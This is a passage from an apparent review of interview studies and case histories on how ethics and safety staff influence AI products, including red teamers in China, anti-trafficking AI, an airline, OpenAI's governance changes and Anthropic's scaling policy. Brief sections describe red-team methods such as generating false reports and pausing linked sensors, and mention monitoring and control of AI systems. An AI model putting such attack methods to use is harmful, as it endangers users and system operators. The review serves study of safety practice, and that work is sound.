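For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 American professionals at eight companies between February and July 2023. Some teams had standardised parts of their work, with reusable testing tools, required documentation and defined steps for product release, but they still lacked authority over products. One participant had worked in a team that had its own engineers and designers but no product, so its members had to find products to work on.

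These professionals made progress by arguing that regulation was coming and that ethical problems were quality defects. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the start-up term for the simplest product worth releasing. Concerns that fitted neither argument were hard to pursue. Ethics staff could draw on regulatory and commercial logics, but those logics determined which of their concerns the company considered.

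### Scientific caution and investors' expectations in start-ups

Founders of new companies have more authority than an ethics team, but they depend on outsiders for money. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 American start-ups to find out how they dealt with this dependence. The companies had raised less than $50 million or had gone no further than a Series B round, usually the second large round of venture capital. Seven of the entrepreneurs worked in health care, six in business analytics and five in fitness and wellness.

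The entrepreneurs valued careful methods and modest claims, as scientists do. Investors and customers expected speed and big promises, and most could not judge the technology themselves. One entrepreneur explained that junior employees at investment firms fear being the one who turned down the next Lyft, the ride-hailing company. When two others presented the scientific merits of their technology, investors dismissed it as a "science project" or a "high school project".

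Most of the 23 entrepreneurs marketed their companies with the term "AI", although 13 described it as a vague label that mainly helped to impress outsiders. They also adjusted their statistics. One said that his audience wanted to see an accuracy of at least 90 per cent and didn't ask what the number measured. If the right answer was among a model's three best guesses in 86 per cent of cases, for example, the company could count the five best guesses instead and report a figure above 90 per cent without improving the model. Another entrepreneur had trained his models on varied data so that they would work for more people. His accuracy figures then looked worse than those of competitors who used uniform data, and his company lost credibility as a result.

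The entrepreneurs reported that inside their companies they selected data carefully and chose suitable tests, and one said that academic collaborators had validated the models independently. Winecoff and Watkins interpret the gap between marketing and practice as concealment, which Oliver classes as a form of avoidance in response to outside pressure. This reverses the usual pattern of decoupling, because the daily work is more principled than the public message. However, the researchers did not inspect the models, and their evidence of internal rigour comes from the people responsible for it, including founders who admitted exaggerating for investors and so have a reason to insist that the science is sound.

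Some of the exaggeration had little to do with investors. Many entrepreneurs spoke of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, as superior to other techniques. One chief technology officer had decided that he needed it when his company had not yet collected any data. Yet most who used it relied on transfer learning, which adapts a model that someone else has trained. Investors would hardly notice the difference, so Winecoff and Watkins suggest that the entrepreneurs were seeking status among their peers or reassuring themselves. If many start-ups build on the same few models, their products may all inherit the same biases, even in a market that looks diverse.

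The entrepreneurs did not always give in. One listed scientific references on the product's website, against marketers' usual advice, because the references attracted the right early customers. Several avoided venture capital because they expected investors to demand rapid growth or publicity, and five used crowdfunding. Another had refused client requests that made the company uncomfortable. But how far founders could follow a professional logic depended partly on their finances. One admitted that being able to decline money was a luxury, and Winecoff and Watkins point out that women and Black and Latinx founders raise less than others and have fewer investors to choose from.

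### Privacy law and medical-device approval

Most of the entrepreneurs supported privacy law and the personal autonomy it protects. Some adopted protections before any law required them, partly because they saw a competitive advantage. One company had chosen to operate only in markets with looser rules, but the entrepreneur who described this expected it to work only for a while.

They were less positive about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that approves medical devices. All but one of those who discussed its process for AI products found it legally or financially burdensome. One had wanted to build a device that would confirm that a medical test was normal. To win approval, the company would have had to show that the device could rule out every possible disease, which she thought would require better-than-human performance. The company switched to a product that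 she considered more profitable but less useful to society. Some others worked in legal grey areas and published their results in journals or white papers, seeking professional legitimacy instead of regulatory approval.

Winecoff and Watkins offer two explanations for the contrast between the entrepreneurs' attitudes to privacy law and to FDA review. The first is that privacy law matched values the entrepreneurs already held, whereas FDA review seemed to them to obstruct innovation and favour established companies. The second is that privacy rules apply to everyone in much the same way, while FDA approval varies from case to case and takes money and expertise that start-ups lack. The interviews give the second explanation considerable support. One entrepreneur thought the agency asked for relatively little data but supplying it cost a lot, and another would have started preparing for approval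 as soon as possible if it were cheaper. The same entrepreneurs accepted that patients need protection, and one said that customers trusted FDA approval more than statistics. Comparing well-funded and poorly funded medical start-ups would help to settle the matter, since the well-funded ones should resent FDA review less if cost is the main cause.

Ethics workers at larger companies mostly wanted more regulation. Those who spoke to Ali and colleagues thought financial penalties would make executives take the work seriously, and that legal standards would spare individual employees from deciding alone what counts as fair. But they feared uniform rules, such as a requirement that every platform collect demographic data about its users. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief on the study, argues that government should also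 protect ethics workers.

Evidence from corporate privacy work is mixed on whether law gives ethics staff more influence. Rakova and colleagues cite Bamberger and Mulligan, who found that ambiguity about privacy obligations gave internal experts more autonomy and power, because companies relied on their judgement. Ahlawat and colleagues cite Ari Waldman, who found that privacy staff produced extensive documentation while their employers limited their contact with product design. Both findings could be true of different companies. The discretion that vague law gives experts protects users only if those experts can apply it to the product.

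### One concern through a product cycle

These researchers' interviews cover each stage of raising a concern, though none of them followed a single concern from beginning to end. Suppose a large company plans a feature that transcribes voice messages, and a member of the ethics team suspects it will make more mistakes with some regional accents.

Professional logic is most likely to influence a product while the team is still planning it. Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that advice at this stage could change the direction of a project. But product teams do not have to ask for advice, so an ethics worker learns of a planned feature only if she knows someone on the team. The professionals Ahlawat and colleagues studied spent much of their time building such relationships.

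She then asks for recordings of more speakers. The product manager controls the budget, so the decision belongs to the corporate hierarchy. It may help if she doesn't mention fairness. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the word and described her role to teams as helping them make a better product. Commercial logic then supports the extra recordings, as long as the speakers are customers the company wants.

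The engineers run the test and find that scores differ between accents. They ask the person responsible for ethics what score they have to reach, perhaps 80 or 85 per cent. No law sets a figure, and experts disagree about how to measure fairness, so neither regulatory nor professional logic provides a number she can hold the team to.

Commercial logic is at its strongest shortly before a launch. An ethics worker who objects three weeks beforehand threatens a date on which other people's performance evaluations depend, and she needs a senior executive to support a delay. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would do so. A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project, which could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval. Under such a rule, she would not have to find an executive to support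 her.

If the feature ships and a newspaper reports the errors, the company starts treating her concern as a legal and reputational risk. The general counsel gets involved, and the company pays for the recordings. Her finding is the same as before the launch, but executives now act on it because they fear how customers and regulators will react. If no newspaper reports the errors, the company may do nothing.

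### What interviews can establish

Interviews are good evidence of how people justify decisions and what they believe is holding them back. They can also reveal things that documents hide. The ethics worker who avoided the word "fairness" would leave few traces for a researcher counting terms in company records, even if she changed several products. Only she could explain that she used commercial language to persuade while another concern guided her, a tactic that resembles a hijacked logic.

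Interviews provide much less evidence of how common a problem is. Eleven of Rakova and colleagues' 26 interviewees were volunteers, but this 42 per cent share cannot be generalised to all such workers, because the researchers recruited through referrals and people tend to refer others like themselves. Winecoff and Watkins state that their sample was not meant to represent AI entrepreneurs in general, and that they did not explore any theme to the point where new interviews would have added nothing.

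Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. It is hard to tell which way these refusals bias the results. Dissatisfied employees may be keener to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are, but employees with the most serious concerns may have the most to fear from talking.

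The studies also rely heavily on the ethics staff's side of the dispute. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical issues rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. His interview shows how different a launch can look from the product side. A few more interviews like it might have revealed reasons that the ethics staff never heard.

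Interview questions also shape the answers. The interview guide for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, includes questions about the business benefits of responsible AI and about personal incentives. These questions are reasonable, but a manager who answers in commercial terms has not revealed a commercial logic, because the interviewer introduced those terms.

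Finally, interviews cannot establish how ethics work affects products. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that product teams feared fairness measures would reduce accuracy, but that this did not happen in practice. To check this, a researcher would need to compare the model before and after the change. Anonymity often makes that impossible because readers cannot match a claim to a product. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), which concerns AI used to combat exploitation, omits even job titles and the names of technologies because the field is so small that readers might have recognised the interviewees.

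### Access to frontier labs

Recent studies suggest that the older problems persist. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical research, found that nearly every paper mentions a lack of organisational support. Work from 2024 and 2025 indicates some improvement as companies created dedicated roles, but they still assigned far more people to building AI than to making it responsible. Start-ups struggled more than large companies.

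Some researchers have worked inside companies or teams that develop AI. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), the first author spent 12 weeks on a team developing a large language model, taking part in meetings and informal discussions. A researcher on the team can watch people make a decision and compare it with their later explanation, but may also find the team's assumptions harder to question. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) studied a company whose AI governance officer was the paper's first author. The company held a workshop with eight employees, which an outside researcher helped to run, and checked the manuscript for confidential information but did not edit the findings. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) interviewed 25 AI practitioners at a large software company, including safety analysts,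 about disabled users. Other researchers have interviewed members of red teams.

None of this work is an independent study of the safety staff at a frontier lab, and no outside researcher appears to have published an ethnography from inside one by late 2026, so outsiders have to use other material. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), which compares OpenAI, Meta and other companies, relies on published reports to describe restructuring and departures at OpenAI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements of its pace of development and OpenAI's description of how it monitors its coding agents. Companies choose what to measure and publish in such documents. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview, describes a writer who holds long off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, and reports that these researchers acknowledge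 the risks of AI but keep building it. People may speak more freely off the record, but others cannot check what they said.

AI companies have given evaluators better access to their models than they have given social scientists to their staff. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, test internal models and examine non-public evidence for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

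Without field studies of frontier safety staff, any claim about them based on the older interviews is an extrapolation. They could be in a stronger position than the ethics workers. Many of them measure dangerous capabilities against written thresholds, so an engineer who asks what score counts as a failure can get an answer, and some of their employers present safety as part of the company's purpose. But they work on the products that matter most to their employers commercially, and confidentiality may make it harder for them to seek outside support. Former employees are easier to reach, but those who left over safety may see their companies differently from those who stayed.

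An agreement like METR's could let a social scientist attend the launch meetings for several models and record who asked for more time, why, and whether they got it. The researcher could compare these notes with the test results and the models the company released. If the company could remove trade secrets from the study but not unflattering findings, the study would also show how often safety staff get their way when they object, which interviews alone cannot establish.

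## Field studies of red teams and of AI projects in different sectors

Most of the ethics workers in the earlier interviews had commercial employers, so their accounts are not enough to separate the effect of the profit motive from that of anything else those employers had in common. Comparing different settings helps. If a government team and a social media company test AI in the same way, profit is unlikely to be the whole reason, and private ownership alone cannot explain any difference in how two private companies treat the same problem.

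Three recent studies allow such comparisons, covering red teamers in China, people who build AI to fight human trafficking, and three departments of a European airline. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, because outsiders rarely get to watch this work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on 22 interviews with AI practitioners, explains that companies often keep their red teaming confidential and that universities usually do so until publication. The researchers based their questions on datasets and articles that the participants had already published, to make them less likely to idealise their work.

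### Red teamers in China

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, report interviews with 17 people in China who test generative AI for content that could harm users, or who work closely with such tests. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The evidence about commercial practice comes mainly from eight people, six inside technology companies and two at independent red-teaming firms. The paper also lists two people on government projects and five university researchers. This is one of several breakdowns in the paper that add up to only 15. The researchers seem to have left out their first two interviewees, whose interviews they used to develop the questions. They don't state this, but the reported average age of 26 matches the participant table only without those two people.

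One tester at a technology company starts the day by reading about new AI systems and possible threats. He plans tests with colleagues, sets up a test environment, simulates attacks, and writes a report that suggests improvements to other departments. In cybersecurity, a red team traditionally attacks a system while a separate blue team defends it, but in several of these organisations the same people did both. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated testing tools but did not rely on them, and participants complained that existing ones were inaccurate or did not fit their needs.

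Testers in industry rarely chose the risks they looked for. One participant works at a social media company whose AI system writes comments under users' posts. The four people on his team each monitor part of a fixed list of keywords, and their discussions don't go beyond it. An outside specialist who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce them. University researchers chose risks based on their own expertise or the literature.

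The two keyword lists suggest that a regulatory logic can shape testing in both commercial and public settings. A company may obey such a list to avoid punishment, but that doesn't explain why a government project works the same way. This evidence comes from the experience of two people, and Ren and colleagues do not say who compiled the company's list. A list also lets testers do their job without knowing whom they are protecting. When the researchers asked who that was, the answers were vague, ranging from teenagers to the customers of one shopping platform.

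Ren and colleagues identify three ways organisations weaken red teaming. One is organisational resistance, where an organisation refuses or delays the changes the findings call for. Eleven participants described tests that began after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before public release, when changes are expensive. In one project, testers of a weather prediction system generated false disaster reports and found a way to pause the sensors linked to the system. Leaders at first thought the false reports might be useful for social media promotion. When it became clear that the weakness was in the system's architecture and the defenders could not repair it, the leaders angrily ordered the testers to stop.

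Under organisational inertia, a red team finds few faults because its setting discourages thorough scrutiny, so the system may still be unsafe. One participant said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, which makes them less creative and easier to defend against. Another said that a manager told his team not to use attacks that had already appeared online, because the engineers would have fixed those weaknesses. This discouraged the team from checking whether the engineers had fixed them.

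"Organisational mediocracy" means that an organisation fixes only the worst problems, typically to satisfy a regulator. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that safety violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single her employer out, so it put shareholders first. The company aimed to be the second-least compliant in the industry, because the least compliant would attract attention and the safest would sacrifice customer experience.

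Incentives are enough to explain the engineer's example. If regulators punish only the worst offender, a company that cares only about profit will pay to be slightly better than that offender. Resistance also fits the incentive model, because redesigning a product costs money and delays its launch. Inertia fits less well, since a company that pays for tests would normally want to learn from them. Inertia is closer to the form of decoupling in which staff follow a procedure that doesn't achieve its purpose, although incentives could still explain it if the company mainly wanted a reassuring result.

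The study contains other signs that commerce is not the only influence. Red teams were small and junior in public projects too. One government project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers, and a red team linked to a government research institute consisted of four part-time interns. A company developing AI for psychological therapy arranged for a counsellor to support test users who showed signs of distress, and a participant called this a duty. Gender also affected who did which work. A woman at the e-commerce company said that managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, partly because they thought it harmed the men's health. Only two of the participants were women, so the study cannot show how common this is.

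Ren and colleagues adapted a model from media studies to sort their material into individual, organisational and technological influences, and did not use the concept of institutional logics. Interpreting the keyword lists as regulatory logic and the e-commerce company's strategy as market logic is therefore an inference from accounts the researchers collected for another purpose.

### AI against human trafficking

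People who build AI to fight human trafficking share a goal that almost everyone considers good, but they work for police forces, companies, universities and charities. Thao Do-Ngoc and Emma Carmel interviewed 14 of them between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, a preprint dated November 2026. They chose people from varied settings to compare how each recognised and responded to ethical problems.

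Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four "moral economies". A moral economy is the set of values and obligations a community uses to tell good work from bad, and one person can draw on several.

People whose outlook centres on safety and agency want those at risk to control what others know about them, and worry that data will expose them to harm. People mainly concerned with hidden exploitation consider failing to find victims the greatest wrong, so they value linking scattered records. An outlook centred on corporate risk is common in work on supply chains, where harm to workers gets most attention when it could bring legal penalties, bad publicity or pressure from investors. The fourth outlook concerns who has the right to define trafficking and whether the data represent it accurately. For example, a researcher at an international organisation pointed out that changes in recorded cases show how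 many people received help, which may differ from how many were exploited.

The study also follows concerns through four moments: perception, when someone recognises a problem; judgement, when they weigh it against other aims; action, when they try to do something about it; and "socio-technical materialisation", when their response becomes part of a system or a working routine. A concern can disappear at any of these points. A participant with a law-enforcement background had nothing to add when asked whether demographic indicators might lead to racial profiling, so that concern hardly reached perception. A researcher developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with its future users, but the fellowship provided no money, contacts or mandate for this, so the concern was lost at action.

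### Privacy in three anti-trafficking projects

Three participants who dealt with privacy show that people with a shared purpose can differ widely. One leads a programme at a non-profit whose chatbot gives information to people who may be suffering exploitation. Another develops investigative tools in the private sector. The third is an academic who builds analytical tools for police and border agencies.

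The programme lead, the investigative developer and the academic already differed in what they saw as a privacy problem. The programme lead assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so any trace of a conversation was a danger. The investigative developer saw traces as a way to find exploitation, and combined advertising data, network traffic records and other open and closed sources. This developer understood privacy as a duty under European data protection law to protect the data already held. The academic saw the value of linked data but also worried about surveillance and the blurred line between trafficking, smuggling and illegal immigration.

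The developer argued that protecting data above all else hinders the fight against exploitation, citing investigations of child trafficking. The academic accepted that linking personal data could help the police but thought that identifying individuals was far riskier than analysing patterns, and that protecting human rights fully justified the resulting limits on investigators. The non-profit's team was still debating whether to let the chatbot pass users to a human advocate, because that would mean transferring sensitive information. The programme lead rejected the technology industry's habit of launching first and repairing the damage later.

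What each person did depended on what they could influence. The programme lead's organisation ran the service and developed it with people who had experienced exploitation. The academic proposed making security work more humanitarian and challenged the practice of prioritising only women and children, under which a man could never count as highly vulnerable. The developer relied on several layers of checks and left the final decision to the courts.

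The results differed accordingly. The chatbot has no user accounts, collects no IP addresses and resets after two hours of inactivity. Users can leave quickly by pressing a button, and contracts limit how long outside suppliers may keep data. The investigative developer's responsible-AI procedures consist of labelling, auditing and validating data, including spot checks for bias. These checks can make the results more reliable but do not address whether anyone should have collected the data. The academic's protection-oriented model for assessing vulnerability was little used.

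Some of this difference comes from the tasks. A chatbot can give advice without knowing who is asking, while an investigator looking for a particular victim eventually needs a name. But the tasks do not explain all of it, because the academic also built tools for police and still objected to identifying individuals. Similarly, frontline staff wanted a worker-screening tool to store photographs so that they could distinguish workers with similar names. The developers, at a research institute, left the photographs out because they judged them too risky for the workers.

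Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people said about their systems and did not observe anyone building or using them. They also did not interview any survivors or affected workers, so the study cannot show whether the chatbot's precautions protect its users or whether the investigative tools harm innocent people.

### Automation and human judgement at an airline

*In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust?* (Giannitsas, Sun and Baptista, 2026) examines how a European airline decided which tasks to automate and where AI should only assist staff. It is a nested case study, which compares several units within one organisation. The researchers interviewed 21 people, mostly in three departments, and analysed annual reports and other documents. One researcher, a former employee, spent 48 hours taking part in meetings and demonstrations.

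The researchers identify two logics. The values of the instrumental–analytic logic are calculation, consistency and repeatable performance, and the researchers interpret it as a mixture of market and corporate logics. The values of the contextual–normative logic are practical fit, responsiveness to circumstances and ethical responsibility, and they interpret it as a mixture of professional and community logics. Staff trusted AI and automated the task when it satisfied the first set of values and raised few concerns about the second. When they still trusted its calculations but had come to doubt its handling of context or ethics, they combined it with human judgement.

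All three departments ended up with such a combination. The customer department built a model to group customers for a marketing campaign, but the marketing staff could not make sense of its 11 groups, so the analysts rebuilt the process around what marketing could use. The data science lab built a tool to predict how much cargo each flight could carry. On one flight it predicted space for 450 kilograms, and the cargo manager cautiously sent 350, but even that did not fit. The lab then began coordinating regularly with other departments and comparing its predictions with actual loads.

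The revenue department used a pricing platform from an outside supplier. Its analysts saw little risk in the platform but doubted at first that it could add much to their own experience, so they used it only for recommendations. When they followed its advice to raise fares on a route shared with a low-cost rival, the flights still filled up, so they automated pricing on similar routes. Then a train accident left residents of one region with no way to travel except by air, and the platform raised prices in response to the extra demand. The analysts stopped it because they did not want to exploit people in an emergency.

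The pricing case is the study's best evidence that more than immediate profit influenced the analysts, because they stopped the platform while it was working as designed. But one analyst mentioned the time and money it would take to regain passengers' trust, so a company concerned only with long-term profit might have done the same.

The researchers' assignment of logics is also open to question. The customer analysts, several of whom had doctorates, avoided other departments to protect their scientific integrity and cared most about sound methods. This looks more like professional logic than a mixture of market and corporate logics. The pressure to consider context came from marketing, and the head of the analysts eventually justified doing so by saying that the company paid them to increase revenue. In this department, professional logic seems to have favoured automation until commercial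 logic brought back human judgement.

The study by Giannitsas and colleagues also risks circularity, because they developed the two logics from the same interviews that they use to explain the staff's decisions. They turned to institutional theory only later in the analysis. They could check interviews, documents and observation against one another, but their explanation still needs to be tested on separate data.

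The airline mainly uses AI, but two of the three departments built their own models, so the study has some relevance to developers. It shows that technically trained staff may regard advice from outsiders as a threat to good work, which could also happen in an AI lab. The Chinese red teamers divided work between people and machines in a similar way. One used ChatGPT to produce many versions of false information for his attacks, while others said that recognising harmful content still required human judgement.

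The study is much less informative about decisions to release a model. The cargo team learned of its mistakes when freight did not fit into an aircraft, and could then correct the tool. A developer of general-purpose models may never learn how a model harmed someone, and may be unable to recall a model once it has published the weights. The airline also did not have to decide whether to sell its tools.

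### Why a shared purpose did not lead to shared practice

| Study | Setting | Logics | Practice affected | Design | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Companies, universities and government projects in China | Regulatory and commercial, inferred from the accounts | Choice of risks to test and response to findings | 17 interviews | Few company employees; no observation |
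| Do-Ngoc and Carmel | Law enforcement, business, research and survivor support | Investigative, protective, commercial and compliance | Collection and use of personal data | 14 interviews | No observation; no survivors; training and setting overlap |
| Giannitsas and colleagues | Three departments of a European airline | Instrumental–analytic and contextual–normative | Automating tasks or assisting staff | 21 interviews, 48 hours of observation, documents | One company; same data used to identify and apply the logics |

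Two people in the anti-trafficking study worked in the private sector but described different priorities, so private ownership cannot explain the differences the study found. The investigative developer spoke mainly of finding victims. The head of a supply-chain platform said that most companies did not care about exploitation until investors pressured them, and that revenue had to come first.

Legal duties explain practice best when they are specific. A list of several thousand forbidden terms leaves a tester little to interpret, and the two Chinese testers who worked with keyword lists did similar work for very different organisations. Data protection law leaves more room for judgement, and the investigative developer interpreted it narrowly. However, the anti-trafficking study withholds participants' locations to protect their identities, so readers cannot tell which participants were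 subject to the same rules. The airline's departments had the same employer and were probably subject to much of the same law, yet they began with different attitudes to AI.

Professional training could explain those attitudes. The customer analysts had scientific backgrounds and trusted their model from the start, while the pricing analysts valued years of experience with particular routes and doubted that software could replace it. But the difference could also be due to the customer analysts having built their own model, while the pricing analysts were using someone else's. In the anti-trafficking study, Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that the academic's training made it easier to notice problems that others working on police tools overlooked. The academic also worked for a university, so the influence of training is hard to separate from the employer's.

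The logic of the setting best explains the broad pattern. People who supported victims tended to see personal data as a source of danger, investigators saw it as evidence, and those who advised companies thought in terms of corporate risk. Training better explains the exceptions, such as people who questioned the usual assumptions of their setting after working in more than one field. This conclusion is tentative, because people often choose employers that suit their training. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also selected participants mainly for the variety of their settings, and recognised the importance of participants' careers only during the analysis. A stronger comparison would include former police officers who now work for survivor charities, and former charity workers who now build tools for the police.

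None of the three explanations accounts for every case in which someone recognised a problem but did not act on it. The developers of the worker-screening tool said that being in a research institute gave them time to visit users and revise their work. The researcher with the fellowship had similar intentions but no such support, and eventually lost motivation. Even tools already in use sometimes disappeared when the staff responsible for them left.

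## Case histories: how frontier labs changed their governance and safety commitments

Case histories follow an organisation for years, so they can show whether a commitment lasts once it becomes expensive to keep. Interviews and field studies usually capture only one moment. OpenAI and Anthropic suit this approach because each adopted a legal structure meant to limit the influence of commercial logic on its decisions, and each later changed its public commitments. Much of the evidence comes from documents the companies published, which show what they promised more reliably than why they promised it.

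### OpenAI from donations to investment

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to encourage researchers to publish, and to share any patents with the world. Donors including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services, who expected no financial return, committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The nonprofit held formal authority, and the founders hoped that its goal and structure would attract the best researchers. The founders appealed to the professional logic of open science and to a public-benefit mission, which resembles the social welfare logic of the social enterprises that Pache and Santos studied.

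By 2018 OpenAI had missed its financial targets and was losing cash, according to the Columbia Business School teaching case *What are the areas of concern for OpenAI's corporate governance structure?* In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary. According to the management professor Alnoor Ebrahim (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*), Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, in exchange for a share of future profits capped at 100 times its initial investment. The first billion could therefore earn up to $100 billion, so the cap limited only extraordinary profits.

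Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board, so the nonprofit kept formal authority while the laboratory came to depend on an investor for money. OpenAI justified the change as a way to raise capital for its mission, which officially made commercial logic a means to a public end.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their work (OpenAI, 2023). The statement did not accuse him of releasing an unsafe model. The remaining directors were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders who held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They based their authority on their duty to OpenAI's mission and the principles of its charter.

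OpenAI's board had clear legal authority but controlled neither the money nor the staff. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's employees, most of whom threatened to leave. Aspan (2023), in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, quotes the columnist Matt Levine asking what the point of controlling OpenAI would be if everyone quit to join Altman at Microsoft.

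The board's chosen successors did not support it either. Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, pressed for Altman's return. Emmett Shear, who replaced her after two days, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Altman returned within five days, and nearly the whole board resigned. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

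Investors had an obvious commercial reason to want Altman back. The employees' reasons are harder for outsiders to infer from their revolt. Many had a financial stake in the company's growth, but they may also have trusted him, or believed that the mission would fail if the company fell apart.

### OpenAI's restructuring and its safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways for people to control AI systems more capable than themselves. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products, appealing to professional standards against commercial priorities. The technology outlet Platformer, in a report Ebrahim cites, said OpenAI has since disbanded its Mission Alignment team as well. A company can reassign a dissolved team's members and continue their work,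 so these decisions are weaker evidence of a reduced commitment to safety than they may appear. But they do show that the teams existed only as long as executives wanted them to.

Investors had more protection, because the $6.6 billion they provided in late 2024 would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company with no cap on profits. The nonprofit still had formal authority, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to be satisfied that a conversion would protect its charitable assets. OpenAI reached an agreement with them in October 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used regulatory logic to defend it, citing concessions that would keep charitable assets serving their intended purpose. OpenAI wanted to attract more investment, and two months after the agreement the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

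The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and appoints all of its directors. Microsoft owns 27 per cent. Ebrahim argues that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but this confuses ownership with control. Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the interests of society as well as those of shareholders, but they decide how to weigh the two. On safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, and a committee of the Foundation's board may be able to halt a release.

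Ebrahim's other, stronger objection is that all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so the people who are supposed to oversee the company are mostly its own directors. A coalition of Californian nonprofits wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit. Health Net, a Californian health insurer, set a partial precedent when it became a for-profit company in 1992 and regulators required it to transfer 80 per cent of its equity to a separate foundation.

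The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings changed at about the same time. In earlier forms, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, its mission was to ensure "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of what people can do. Ebrahim interprets the removal of "safely" as a sign that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safety.

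Other documents weaken this reading. The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 already described the mission almost exactly as the new form does, without "safely". Aspan, writing that month, quoted OpenAI's most recent tax return, which also lacks the word. If both quotations from the forms are accurate, "safely" was added late and soon removed. The removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is more informative. That phrase dated from the founding announcement, and it disappeared as OpenAI was giving investors ordinary shares.

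### Anthropic's trust and scaling policy

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made it a public benefit corporation. It accepted investment from the start, so it never had to convert a charity into a business. Its main safeguard against investors is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company who elect some of its directors.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. Such frameworks link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. For example, if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to strengthen its protections against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training"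 if safeguards fall behind.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a broader exception in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

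The policy did change what the company built. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated these safeguards in May 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, describes the work this required. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into production systems, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who sold access to the models had to run the same checks. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something like the policy, though he is unsure the result was worth the effort.

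Anthropic's compliance was good but incomplete. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that a 2024 review found some evaluations were completed three days late and others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

### The end of the pause pledge

Version 3.0 dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the accompanying post. First, tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth.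 Third, one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND, a research organisation, which considers the highest standard of security for a model "currently not possible".

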